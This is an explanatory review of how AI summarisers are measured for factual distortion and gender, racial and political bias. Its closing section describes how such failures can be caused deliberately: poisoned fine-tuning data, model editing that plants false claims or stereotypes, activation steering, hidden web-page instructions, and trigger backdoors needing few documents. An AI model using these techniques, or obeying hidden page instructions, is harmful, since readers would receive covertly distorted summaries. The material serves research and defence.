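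Across 16 summarisation systems, the index correlated at 0.66 with human ratings, compared with 0.53 for ROUGE. With so few systems, the index's true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.24 to 0.87, so this is weak evidence that it is better. Its separate scores are probably its most useful feature, since a developer can use them to decide whether to look for wrong names or wrong figures.

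### How often current models distort

In the summaries labelled by Ding and colleagues, 3% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sentences were unfaithful, compared with 6% of GPT-5's and 32% of those by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The summaries averaged about five sentences. If errors were independent, about 27% of five-sentence summaries would contain at least one error at GPT-5's rate, and 14% at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Independence is a reasonable approximation because Ding and colleagues found that an error in one sentence hardly predicted an error in the next. But some articles are harder to summarise than others, and if errors cluster in summaries of those articles, fewer summaries would contain one.

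These rates are not typical of everyday use. The articles came from FaithBench, a benchmark of cases selected for their difficulty, and GPT-5 dates from August 2025. Rates also vary with the type of document. When Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to check summaries by the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it found unfaithful wording in 17% of the summaries from CNN/DailyMail and 25% from XSum, compared with the 30% for chats.

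Vectara runs a leaderboard that ranks models by how often they add or change facts when summarising. The company introduced a harder version that tests models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a private set of articles. According to DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, a third-party listing updated in May 2026, the leaderboard covers more than 7,700 documents and uses HHEM-2.3, Vectara's commercial detector. Keeping the articles private makes it harder for developers to train on them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a flagged summary is wrong.

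A leaderboard of this kind reports how often a detector flags summaries, which can differ considerably from how often they are wrong. Let $p$ be the true error rate, $r$ the share of errors the detector finds and $f$ the share of faithful items it flags by mistake. The measured rate $q$ and the corrected estimate of $p$ are:

$$q = pr + (1-p)f, \qquad p = \frac{q-f}{r-f}$$

Ding and colleagues' figures give GPT-5 an $r$ of 71% and an $f$ of about 6% as a detector. If 6% of a model's sentences were unfaithful, GPT-5 would flag 9.9% of them all. If only 3% were unfaithful, it would still flag 8.0%. The measured rate would fall by only a fifth even though the true rate had halved. HHEM-2.3's error rates may be higher or lower than GPT-5's, but any detector with false alarms will understate good models' progress in this way.

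### How reliable human labels are

Estimates of $r$ and $f$ depend on human labels, so mistakes in those labels also affect the corrected rate. Benchmarks often give each summary a single label, on the assumption that "faithful" means every sentence is supported. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested whether annotators apply this rule or accept summaries that are mostly right.

They had five open models judge every sentence in four benchmarks, then combined the verdicts for each summary by taking the minimum or the mean. If annotators follow the strict rule, their labels should match the minimum better. The mean had the higher correlation for all five judges on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. With Qwen3-32B, the most accurate judge, the differences were small:

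| Benchmark | Correlation with minimum | Correlation with mean |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 |

Mistakes by the judges could produce the same pattern, because one false alarm changes the minimum much more than the mean. To check this, an annotator labelled all 492 sentences of 100 summaries without seeing the judges' verdicts. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, and the weakest judge disagreed on up to 29%. Zhang, Feng and Zhou calculated that these error rates were too low to explain the pattern.

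HaluEval shows the largest gap for Qwen3-32B, but it is doubtful evidence about people because Ding and colleagues list its annotator as ChatGPT. If they are right, only AggreFact-Other gives consistent evidence from all five judges that people average.

A direct check of the labels is more convincing than the correlations. Zhang, Feng and Zhou looked for summaries labelled "faithful" in which all five judges had flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2% of the summaries labelled faithful in AggreFact-CNN, 7% in DiverSumm and 40% in AggreFact-Other. An annotator reviewed the sentences that all five judges had flagged in up to 25 of these summaries per benchmark, and confirmed errors in 10 of 13 sentences from AggreFact-CNN, 5 of 10 from DiverSumm and 22 of 28 from AggreFact-Other. So roughly three in ten of the "faithful" labels in AggreFact-Other may be wrong, but fewer than one in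 twenty in the other two. The samples were small, and the annotator knew which sentences to suspect.

A measure chosen because it agrees with people can therefore be too lenient. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (2024) found that the mean sentence score agreed best with human labels when GPT-4o did the scoring, but the minimum agreed best when MiniCheck or a small Llama model did. If people rate mostly correct summaries highly, the measure that best matches their labels may not be the best one for finding a single wrong date.

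Agreement between annotators is often low in this kind of work, as Si and colleagues note, and even unanimous annotators can overlook an ambiguity. In one FaithBench source, Turkey insists that a jet "ignored warnings to leave its airspace", and a summary changed this to Syrian airspace. All the original annotators called this an error, but Ding and colleagues relabelled it as ambiguous because "its" might refer to either country. Ding and colleagues' own labels cannot be used to measure how often two people would independently agree, because a second annotator reviewed the first one's work and both could revise the labels after the software check.

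Such mistakes can make a detector look worse than it is and a summariser look better. Suppose the detector from the leaderboard example flags 9.9% of a model's sentences. If the detector's false-alarm rate is 6%, the model's corrected error rate is also 6%. But if a third of those supposed false alarms were real errors that annotators had missed, the false-alarm rate would be 4% and the corrected error rate almost 9%.

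Comparing two models on the same documents with the same detector avoids some of these problems, because many of the detector's mistakes affect both models. But AlignScore's drop on paraphrased legal summaries means a model that rewords its source heavily could rank below one that copies, even if both get every fact right. To find out whether this has happened, someone has to check a sample of flagged and unflagged sentences from each model against the source.

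## Measuring representational bias

Counting how often summaries mention men and women seems an obvious test for gender bias, but the counts depend on the sources as well as the model. Steen and Markert showed how misleading they can be by scoring their sexist program alongside three others whose workings they also knew. Each program copied sentences from news articles:

- Random picked any three sentences.
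- Lead copied the first three.
- Topic copied six sentences from a sports story, one from a family story and three from anything else.
- Sexist picked the three sentences with the most male words in sports stories and the most female words in family stories, and chose at random elsewhere.

They counted gendered words in the summaries and compared each gender's share with an expected share:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g} \left| P_{\text{summaries}}(g) - P_{\text{expected}}(g) \right|$$

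With two groups, the score is the gap between the actual and expected share of female words. If 35% of the gendered words are female and the tester expects 50%, the score is 0.15. The table gives the results for CNN/DailyMail, where about 38% of the gendered words in the articles were female. The shares in the second column are calculated from the published scores.

| Program | Female share of gendered words | Score if 50% is expected | Score if the articles' share is expected |
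|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35% | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Lead | 38% | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Topic | 24% | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Sexist | 48% | 0.02 | 0.10 |

When the expected share was 50%, the deliberately sexist program looked almost perfect. Sports stories already mentioned few women, so the program had few to remove, and it added many female words to the summaries of family stories. The random program looked much worse because it reproduced the articles' imbalance.

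Using the articles' own share fixes the scores for Random and Lead, but Topic still scores worse than Sexist. Topic doesn't use gender, but it writes more about sport, where only 14% of the gendered words are female, and less about family, where 49% are. The score can't distinguish selecting by subject from selecting by gender. A news site that used Topic would still show its readers fewer women, which may be a good reason to change it.

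### Changing only the group

Counterfactual pairs avoid this problem because both versions of a source have the same topic. Steen and Markert started with 683 newswire articles from OntoNotes, a collection in which human annotators marked the names and pronouns that refer to the same person. These labels let them change every "she" that refers to Dr Khan without relying on software that might make biased guesses. They replaced first names, pronouns and titles, and took the new names from the 1990 US census.

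They made two sets of inputs, each with 20 versions of every article, or 13,660 inputs per set. In the first set, half the people in each article were men and half were women, so both competed for space in the same summary. In the second, everyone in an article had the same gender, so they could trace a consistent difference between the summaries to gender. They left words such as "chairman" unchanged, but changing these by hand in 100 articles made no significant difference to the results.

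*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of how language models prioritise emergency patients, adds two useful controls. The first changes the patient's gender but keeps the name, so "Keisha, 59-year-old female" becomes "Keisha, 59-year-old male". This helps separate the effect of gender from whatever else a new name suggests. The second runs the same input more than once, because models can give different answers even at a setting meant to remove randomness.

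A test for bias should record who loses a role as well as how often the summaries disagree. Suppose a tester summarises the Amira Khan story twice, does the same for 99 similar stories, and finds that the two summaries disagree about who led the review in 13 cases. If the Amira and Tariq versions also disagree in 13 of 100 cases, the name change doesn't seem to have made disagreement more common. But if the woman loses her role in 12 of those 13 cases and the man in only one, the model is probably biased, since chance alone would produce such a lopsided split about three times in 1,000.

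### Three scores for paired sources

Steen and Markert's inclusion score compares how likely a summary is to mention a man and a woman from the source. It uses odds, which are the probability of a mention divided by the probability of no mention. If $p_1$ is the rate for the group mentioned more often and $p_2$ the rate for the other group, the score is:

$$\frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_2/(1-p_2)} - 1$$

If summaries mention 60% of the men and 50% of the women, the odds of being mentioned are 1.5 and 1.0. The score is the larger odds divided by the smaller, minus 1, which gives 0.5. Odds make it easier to compare models that name many people with models that name few, but the same score can represent very different gaps. Rates of 6% and 4.1% also give about 0.5. The score doesn't show which group is mentioned more often, because the larger odds are always divided by the smaller. An unbiased model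 should score 0, and random variation can only push its score above that.

The hallucination score covers invented people and uses the same formula as the word counts, with an expected share of 50% for each gender. If nine in ten invented people are men, the score is 0.4. The maximum is 0.5, when all of them are the same gender. A model that invents a single man across 10,000 summaries gets 0.5, while one that invents 500 men and 500 women gets 0. Because the score measures only the skew, the tester also has to report how many people the model invented.

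To measure distinguishability, the software neutralises names and pronouns, then checks whether each summary is more similar, on average, to summaries of the same article with the same gender than to those with the other gender. If $A$ is the share of summaries for which this is true, the score is:

$$2A - 1$$

Guessing would be right half the time and give 0. A score of 0.24 means the software was right for 62% of summaries.

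### Bias in what the models invented

Steen and Markert applied these measures to seven models: two versions each of BART and Pegasus, which are small models built for summarising, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. They found almost no gender bias in which people the summaries mentioned. The inclusion scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.04, and a score of 0.04 is equivalent to mentioning 50% of one group and 49% of the other.

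To check that their measure could detect bias, Steen and Markert told the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 to focus on the women in the text. Its score rose from 0.04 to 0.71, which shows that the measure can detect a large bias, though it might still miss a small one. News articles also put the most important facts first, so a model that mostly follows that order has little chance to favour anyone. Steen and Markert warn that bias may be greater where choosing the content is harder, such as when a model must combine several documents.

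Between 81% and 94% of the invented people whose gender the software could identify were men, which corresponds to hallucination scores of 0.31 to 0.44. The largest Llama 2 model invented about two people per 100 summaries, compared with about 12 per 100 for the BART model trained on XSum.

Many of these people were real politicians from the time of the article, such as Mikhail Gorbachev or Richard Nixon, whose names a model had restored without marking the change. Part of the male skew therefore reflects who was in the news when the articles appeared. But changing the surnames as well had only a limited effect on the scores. BART and Pegasus also credited articles to CNN and BBC contributors who had not written them, and most of these contributors were men.

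The XSum-trained BART had the highest distinguishability score, at 0.24, while the Llama 2 models scored between 0.04 and 0.09. Steen and Markert read the summaries that differed most and found that this BART model often described women as the "first" to hold a post, with 23 uses of "first woman" or "first female" and one of "first man". They found no similar pattern in the other models, and automatic quality ratings were about the same for men and women.

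Steen and Markert repeated the inclusion test with names typical of Black and white Americans. Six of the seven models scored 0.04 or less. The XSum-trained BART was again the exception, scoring 0.17 because it mentioned people with Black-associated names more often. Steen and Markert did not calculate a hallucination score for race because they did not want to build software that guesses people's race.

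### Mr and Mrs Smith

Summarizing care records involves more choice than summarizing news, because the records list many needs and a short summary can include only some of them. In *Evaluating gender bias in Large Language Models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) used real records from a London local authority in which social workers had described older people's needs. He excluded records that would not make sense with the gender changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, leaving 617 records, each in a male and a female version.

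Four models summarised both versions at six length settings, which gave 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. Some press reports wrongly gave the number of pairs as 29,616. BART and Google's T5, both from 2019, served as benchmarks for two open models from 2024, Google's Gemma (7 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3 (8 billion parameters).

In one pair of summaries, Gemma described Mr Smith as an 84-year-old man living alone with a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". Given the same facts about Mrs Smith, it wrote, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." A manager deciding whom to visit first would probably choose Mr Smith. In another pair, the summary for Mr Smith named his delirium, chest infection and Covid-19, while the one for Mrs Smith mentioned only "health complications".

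Rickman looked for such differences by scoring the sentiment of each summary, counting words on four themes, and comparing the frequency of every individual word. Gemma's summaries of men had more negative sentiment than its summaries of women and contained 5% more words about physical health, 8% more about mental health and 10% more about physical appearance. The average gap was small, with about 4.1 physical-health terms per summary for men and 3.9 for women.

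The individual words differed more sharply. For Gemma, 34 words passed both of Rickman's statistical tests, including these:

| Word in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| text | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| needs | 3,656 | 3,209 |
| despite | 753 | 478 |
| require | 1,498 | 1,845 |
| unable | 276 | 373 |
| complex | 105 | 167 |
| disabled | 1 | 18 |

Gemma often began a woman's summary with a phrase such as "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", but began a man's with the man himself. In a summary limited to 50 tokens, that opening leaves less room for a diagnosis, which may explain part of the gap in health terms. Gemma used the word "needs" more often for women, but it tended to describe their needs in general terms and men's more specifically.

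Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any of the three analyses. BART and T5 fell in between. BART used "emotional" 33 times for women and 6 times for men, and "anxious" once for women and 30 times for men. In one pair, it added a sentence about Ms Smith's "unwise decisions" that was missing from Mr Smith's summary. Overall, BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men. These counts were too low for the difference to be statistically significant, but Rickman points out that even one such sentence could influence a care worker.

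Very little of this bias came from invented details. Rickman searched for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, across all the models, in which a summary used a term that was missing from the record. Of these, 11 were about women and 7 about men. Gemma's bias came mostly from what it left out and how it phrased the rest, so making its summaries more faithful to the record would do little to reduce it.

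### How far to trust the care-records results

The sentiment scores are the weakest part of the study. Rickman tested three sentiment tools on the original records before using them on any summaries. One gave significantly different scores to the male and female versions of the same record, so he dropped it. Without this test, he might have attributed the tool's bias to the summarisers.

The two remaining tools' scores had a correlation of only 0.09, so the tools hardly measured the same thing. As summaries got longer, one tool rated them as more positive and the other as more negative. For BART, one tool rated summaries about women as more positive, while the other rated those about men as more positive. Both tools rated Gemma's summaries as more positive for women, but this doesn't necessarily benefit women, because a care record summary sounds more positive when it lists fewer problems.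 The theme and word counts are easier to interpret.

Llama 3's clean result should also be treated with some caution, because Llama 3 prepared the texts. Rickman had it copy out each record, correcting the spelling, and then write the version with the other gender. He discarded any pair whose versions differed in the number of sentences or, leaving aside words such as "man" and "woman", in the number of words per sentence. Those checks make a large difference in content unlikely. But all the texts were partly in Llama 3's wording, which might make it easier for the model to summarise them consistently. Swapping the words by hand or with fixed rules, as Steen and Markert did, would remove this doubt.

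The result for Gemma is more secure. The same analysis found no significant words in Llama 3's summaries, so the method does not create differences by itself. Rickman also found similar patterns in about 400 artificial case notes, which he published so that others could repeat the work. The records were short (200 to 500 words), and he did not test whether care workers would make different decisions after reading the summaries. His results are for these early versions of the models and may not hold for later ones.

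### Counting harmful descriptors

Thota and Nilizadeh needed a faster check that could screen thousands of training summaries for deliberately added bias. Their disparity score counts the negative or harmful descriptors near each mention of a group. If $f(g, s)$ is that count for group $g$ in summary $s$, and $G$ is the set of groups that the summary mentions, the score is:

$$B(s) = \max_{g \in G} f(g,s) - \min_{g \in G} f(g,s)$$

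A summary that called Dr Khan "strident and inexperienced" but described Tom Reed neutrally would score 2. The software flags summaries that score above a threshold set on clean data.

This check would miss their own example of a biased summary, in which an attack repeatedly casts men as leaders without changing the facts or the sentiment. "Leader" is not a harmful descriptor, so the counts for men and women are both zero, and so is the score. The same applies to the Khan summary that drops "led the review", and to most of the differences between Mr and Mrs Smith. A summary that insults women and does not mention men also scores zero, because the largest and smallest counts belong to the same group.

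The score can also flag accurate summaries, because it does not use the source. "A drunken, violent man attacked two women outside a bar" has two harmful descriptors for men and none for women, so it scores 2, the same as the insult to Dr Khan. If that is what happened, the summary is faithful and the gap is not evidence of bias. News about crime and war will contain many such sentences.

Thota and Nilizadeh describe the check as a rough way to prioritise suspicious examples, and it may work well enough against attacks that add insults. But they also use group disparity to judge whether a model has recovered from such an attack, so a model could pass while still crediting men with women's work. Counting only descriptors that the source does not support would remove the false alarm about the bar fight. To catch a lost leadership role, the software would also have to compare each person's role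 in the summary with their role in the source.

### How newer models fare

*HALF* applied Steen and Markert's gender measures to eight models from 2024 and 2025. Lower scores are better in every column, but the scales differ.

| Model | Word counts | Inclusion | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.012 | 0.048 | 0.500 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.126 | 0.056 | 0.375 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.450 |
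| o4-mini | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.314 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.046 | 0.020 | 0.289 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.421 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.259 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.029 | 0.026 | 0.379 |

The inclusion scores are still low. Even o4-mini's 0.088 is equivalent to mentioning 50% of one group and 48% of the other. The hallucination scores are as skewed as those of the older models, and Claude's is the highest possible. By Steen and Markert's formula, Claude's score means only that all the invented people whose gender could be identified were of one gender, and there may have been very few of them. *HALF* instead takes the score as a sign that Claude struggles with hallucination.

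Larger models were not always fairer. The three-billion-parameter Llama had the best inclusion and hallucination scores of the eight models, and the larger Llama did worse on all three measures. Fairness in other tasks also did not predict fairness in summaries. *HALF* combines results from 12 datasets, including medical questions and CV screening. Claude had the best overall score, 60.7 out of 100, but on summaries alone it scored 0.43 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for the three-billion-parameter Llama.

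*HALF* gives summarisation the lowest weight in its overall score, a third of the weight for medical decisions, partly because readers can usually consult the original. That reason is weaker when so few readers do. *HALF* allows a higher weight in particular settings, and a summary that helps to decide who receives care seems a clear case for one.

Subbiah and colleagues had psychologists rate summaries that three small open models, two Llama and one Qwen, wrote of life-story interviews. The psychologists found more racial stereotypes in summaries about Black interviewees and more gender stereotypes in summaries about men. They generally rated summaries of white people and of women as more faithful, and thought these portrayed the speaker as warmer and more competent. They also noticed omissions that would matter to the speaker, such as a brother's death that was consistently left out of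 the summaries of one interview.

These ratings include judgements that a word count would miss, but they come from only a few interviews. The interviews also differed in content, which may explain some of the gap. The three-billion-parameter Llama produced the fewest stereotypes, which leads Subbiah and colleagues to suggest that more powerful models may learn subtler biases. The comparison covers only three models from two families, so the evidence for this is weak.

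Paired articles can also test for political bias. Steen and Markert cite a 2023 study by Zhou and Tan, who swapped the names of Joe Biden and Donald Trump in news articles and found that summarisers treated the two versions differently. This swap needs more care than a change of gender because the two men have different records, and a model may be right to treat a story differently when it attributes one man's actions to the other.

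### Training a model to ignore the name

Gupta and colleagues tried to reduce bias about nationality and politics with a training method called AdvSumm. It is designed for models such as BART that have two parts, an encoder that turns the source into numbers and a decoder that writes the summary from them. During training, AdvSumm shifts the encoder's numbers slightly in the direction that most increases the loss:

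$$e' = e + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\right)$$

Here $e$ stands for the encoder's numbers, $L$ is the loss and $\epsilon$ sets the size of the shift. The model must then produce the same reference summary from the altered numbers. This training is meant to make the model also write the same summary when only a name changes. The method isn't specific to names or politics, so developers do not need a list of biases to correct.

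To test for nationality bias, Gupta and colleagues used 71,763 biographical articles in which the person's name suggested a different country from the one in the text. They counted how often the summary gave the wrong nationality.

| Model | Ordinary training | AdvSumm |
|---|---|---|
| BART, all names | 5.61% | 1.76% |
| BART, Asian names | 13.41% | 4.42% |
| Flan-T5, all names | 0.76% | 0.72% |
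| Flan-T5, Asian names | 2.39% | 2.33% |

Training with AdvSumm removed about two-thirds of BART's errors but made almost no difference to Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. Flan-T5 without AdvSumm made fewer errors than BART with it, so on this test, switching models helped more than AdvSumm did.

For politics, they trained the models to write neutral summaries from sets of left-wing, right-wing and centrist reports on the same event. They measured slant by adding up scores for emotionally charged words. The total fell from 2.09 to 0.92 for BART and from 3.26 to 0.84 for Flan-T5. This measure is crude, because a calmly worded summary can still favour one side. It is also a total rather than an average, so a model could lower its score by writing shorter summaries.

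Quality fell somewhat alongside the improvement, with ROUGE-1 dropping by two to four points across the tests. When Gupta and colleagues made the shift ten times larger for Flan-T5, the emotional-word score dropped further, to 0.45, but ROUGE-1 fell from 41 to 15. That badly damaged model was the least biased they had trained if judged by the emotional-word score alone.

Lower bias scores also did not make the summaries accurate. In one report, a gunman killed two people at a Texas church before a security volunteer shot him dead. The AdvSumm summary was short and calmly worded, but it added that the gunman had wounded three others, which the report did not mention.

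## How tampering can introduce both while the text stays fluent

Most of the distortions and biases measured so far were unintended. Someone can also cause them deliberately by altering a summariser's training data, the finished model or the text it reads. For summaries, the most direct evidence is for data poisoning during fine-tuning.

### What a model learns from altered summaries

Suppose a council fine-tunes a model on its own reports, and someone has changed a fact in some of the reference summaries. In one 25-word summary, the month the care workers left has been changed from March to May. Training treats all 25 words alike. The model still learns grammar, length and which facts to pick from the 24 unchanged words, but it also learns, as part of its task, to write "May" when the source has "March", and it repeats the alteration on ordinary documents.

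A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, so a model with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests. A summariser poisoned without a trigger shows the planted behaviour all the time, so a test on ordinary documents could expose it if the test compared the summaries with their sources.

The effect depends on how consistent the alterations are. Suppose 10% of the summaries of similar stories give a random wrong month. The loss is then lowest when the model gives the right month a probability of 0.9 and divides the other 0.1 among the wrong ones. Software that always picks the most probable word would still write the right month every time, while software that samples words according to their probabilities would get it wrong in about one in ten summaries. If most of the summaries gave the same wrong month, that month would become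 the most probable word. This example is simplified, because training on one kind of story also affects how a model summarizes others.

Representational bias can enter in the same way. If the reference summaries use "led" for men's roles in reviews and "worked on" for women's, the model can learn that difference, and every sentence it writes may still be grammatical and even true.

### Why ROUGE hardly changes

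The accurate rewrite of the council summary had a ROUGE-1 score of 0.35. Changing its month to May leaves seven matching words instead of eight and lowers the score to 0.30. If a tampered model made a change this size in one summary out of ten, its average score would fall by about 0.4 points on a 100-point scale. Changing software settings can move the score more than that.

The model's test score might not fall. Developers often set aside part of a dataset for testing. If someone altered the dataset before the developer split it, some of the test summaries will also contain wrong facts, and a model that reproduces those errors will score higher than one that gets the facts right.

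A lost role is just as hard to detect. Replacing "led" with "worked on" in the original council summary gives a ROUGE-1 score of 0.94.

### Early experiments with sentiment and abuse

In *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2024) poisoned three small models, BART, T5 and Pegasus, by fine-tuning each on 2,000 examples from a collection of news stories or scientific papers, with between 50 and 1,000 of the summaries altered. Some altered summaries reversed the sentiment of the original, while others added abuse. Reversing the sentiment of 5% of the training summaries had a slight effect, while reversing 30% strongly skewed all three models.

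They also tested whether data altered using one model would affect another. The table shows the lowest and highest results across the pairs of models and the two collections.

| Altered share of training set | Reversed summaries after training on reversed examples | Reversed summaries after training on abusive examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6–59% | 2–5% |
| 20% | 34–80% | 4–8% |
| 30% | 75–89% | 11–38% |
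| 50% | 84–94% | 73–83% |

These results do not include an untampered model for comparison. But the low figures at the top of the last column suggest that reversals are rare in ordinary summaries, so tampering probably caused most of the reversals in the middle column.

At 20% contamination, most models reversed more than half of their summaries, a much stronger effect than the example of the random wrong month would suggest. One likely reason is that reversing a summary changes many words in the same direction, while changing a fact may alter only one. Thota and Nilizadeh also altered examples they expected to have a large effect, so random mistakes at the same rate would probably do less damage. We therefore can't reliably estimate from these figures how often a poisoned model would change a date.

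The tampering was also easy to see in the published example, although most of the summary's sentences were grammatical. After training with 10% altered data, a model summarised a report about stolen rare books by denying nearly everything in it. Thieves had "not stolen" the books, and a dealer "does not tell Sky News" about the loss.

The poisoned models also copied more of their sources instead of rewording them, starting at 7.5% contamination for BART and 10% for T5 and Pegasus. Thota and Nilizadeh left the cause for later research.

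### Four aims, two of them harder to see

Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) added factual distortion and representational bias to the two earlier aims. The examples in the table are invented.

| Aim | Possible effect on the council story | Visible without the source? |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment inversion | "Forty care workers are delighted to be leaving their posts." | Probably |
| Toxicity | The summary ends with an insult to care workers. | Yes |
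| Factual distortion | "Forty care workers will lose their posts in May." | No |
| Representational bias | Women "worked on" reviews that they led, while men "led" them. | No |

Four of the nine small open models they tested were older BART- and T5-type models, and the other five were general language models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Vicuna families. The six datasets covered news, reference articles and scientific papers. In the main tests, the training sets had 5,000 to 30,000 examples, of which 5% to 20% were altered.

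To measure copying, they compared each summary sentence with every sentence in the source, kept the highest similarity and averaged the results:

$$C = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_i \cos(\mathbf{s}_j,\mathbf{d}_i)$$

Here $m$ is the number of sentences in the summary, and $\mathbf{s}_j$ and $\mathbf{d}_i$ are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a summary sentence and a source sentence. The cosine is close to 1 when the two sentences are very similar. Before poisoning, the older models scored about 0.68 to 0.71 and the general ones 0.59 to 0.63. Altering 10% of the examples raised the scores to between 0.77 and 0.90. Scores rose for all four aims, most strongly for toxicity and factual distortion.

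The rise shows that even small factual alterations changed how the models summarised, but not that the models got more facts wrong. A sentence copied exactly from the council story is faithful, and changing "March" to "May" makes it a distortion, but both versions would have a high copying score. Dreyer and colleagues found that summaries closer to the source's wording are generally more faithful, so more copying could mean fewer errors.

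A direct test would compare the share of distorted summaries before and after poisoning. Thota and Nilizadeh do not report that comparison, or an equivalent one for biased portrayals. They do report how much of the unwanted behaviour a repair removed, which implies that the poisoned models showed some. But an 85% reduction could mean hundreds fewer affected summaries or only a handful. Their measure of bias, a count of harmful descriptors, could also miss a summary that leaves out someone's leadership role.

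The one poisoned summary printed in the paper again reverses the sentiment of its source. The source describes an earthquake in Turkey that killed at least 47 people and forced thousands to spend a freezing night outdoors. In the summary, a "minor earthquake" brings "positive developments" and thousands "enjoy outdoor camping experiences". The summary is fluent and seriously distorts the facts, but many readers would find it too strange to believe.

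The evidence that poisoning leaves ROUGE scores largely intact is also indirect. Thota and Nilizadeh state that it does, but they do not publish a comparison of scores for clean and poisoned models. The closest figure is for models retrained without the altered examples, whose ROUGE-1 score changed by 0.000. If they measured the change from the poisoned model, as their description implies, the poisoning had no measurable effect on ROUGE-1. But the zero could also mean that they used the retrained model as the baseline.

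Poisoning is therefore a plausible way to cause both subtle failures, and the altered data clearly affected the models. But these experiments do not show how often a poisoned model would change a date or understate a woman's role.

### Changing the model or the text it reads

A person who cannot alter the training data may still be able to interfere at another stage.

| Method | Who is in a position to use it | Which summaries it affects |
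|---|---|---|
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | Someone who supplies training examples | Those by any model trained on them |
| Model editing | Someone who publishes a modified model | Those by that model |
| Steering | Someone who runs the model | Those written while steering is on |
| Hidden text | Someone who writes a web page | Those of that page |

Engineers developed model editing to correct outdated facts in a model without retraining it from scratch. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, used it to plant false claims, such as that vaccines contain microchips. After editing with one method, the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 gave the planted answer to 90% of questions about everyday facts, up from 1%, and to 52% of questions about specialised scientific facts, up from 2%. The method was less reliable on some other models, with success rates for everyday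 facts as low as 45%.

A single planted stereotype also affected answers to unrelated questions. Chen and colleagues used questions that invite a guess about someone's group, and counted any answer other than "unknown" or similar as biased. After they planted one sentence with a gender stereotype, the share of biased answers rose from 63.8% to 86.4% for questions about gender and from 29.6% to 51.1% for questions about race. These figures are averages over five sentences, planted one at a time. General ability hardly changed. For example, accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions was 62.4% before editing and 62.0% after the same method had planted bias.

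These tests used questions rather than summaries. A summarising model has a source text, which should often outweigh a planted fact. But Li and colleagues found that models sometimes replace a name in the source with one they memorised. If the memorised fact is false, this could make the summary of an accurate source inaccurate. A planted stereotype might also affect which details of a person's work a summary keeps, although the experiment did not test this.

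Similarly, *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) describes planting false biomedical facts in a medical model by changing 1.1% of its weights. The method worked in a test with 1,025 false facts, and the model performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks.

Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, altered the training data instead. In a simulated attack on The Pile, a large public collection of training text, they replaced 0.001% of the tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors but scored as well as clean models on standard medical benchmarks. Such a small share can probably have an effect because the data contains few accurate statements about a narrow topic to offset the false ones.

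Steering leaves a model's weights alone and changes its activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes a text. At a chosen layer of the model, the software adds a fixed list of numbers associated with a trait such as positive sentiment:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here $h$ is the original list of activations, $v$ is the list for the trait and $\lambda$ is the steering strength. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) studied steering as a way to give users control over summaries, not as an attack. They tested thirteen open models with up to 70 billion parameters.

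The results show that a covert failure can become an overt one as steering gets stronger. Steering the sentiment of the eight-billion-parameter Llama at strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 shifted the tone of its summaries while ROUGE stayed stable. Beyond a strength of 2 in either direction, models began to invent facts that fitted the requested trait. At still higher strengths, they repeated the same words. Larger models stayed coherent and faithful at strengths that badly damaged smaller ones.

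Anyone who runs a summariser can also slant it with an ordinary instruction. Braun and colleagues found that asking the one-billion-parameter Llama to emphasise optimistic viewpoints raised its average sentiment from −0.08 to 0.27 on a scale from −1 to 1. That was slightly more than steering at a strength of 1 achieved, and the instruction barely affected the quality of the text. A dishonest operator would therefore have little need to poison the training data.

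A web page's author can tamper with summaries of the page without access to the model. The page can include instructions that are invisible in a browser but still reach software that reads the page's code. If the summariser follows them, the summary may leave out or contradict what visitors see. Cleaning the training data would not remove this risk, because the tampering is in the document. A reader who opened the page would see the mismatch but not the hidden instructions that caused it.

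### How much tampering is realistic

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that some attacks need very little altered data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and made them produce garbled text whenever a trigger appeared. At every size, 250 altered documents were enough to do this reliably, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

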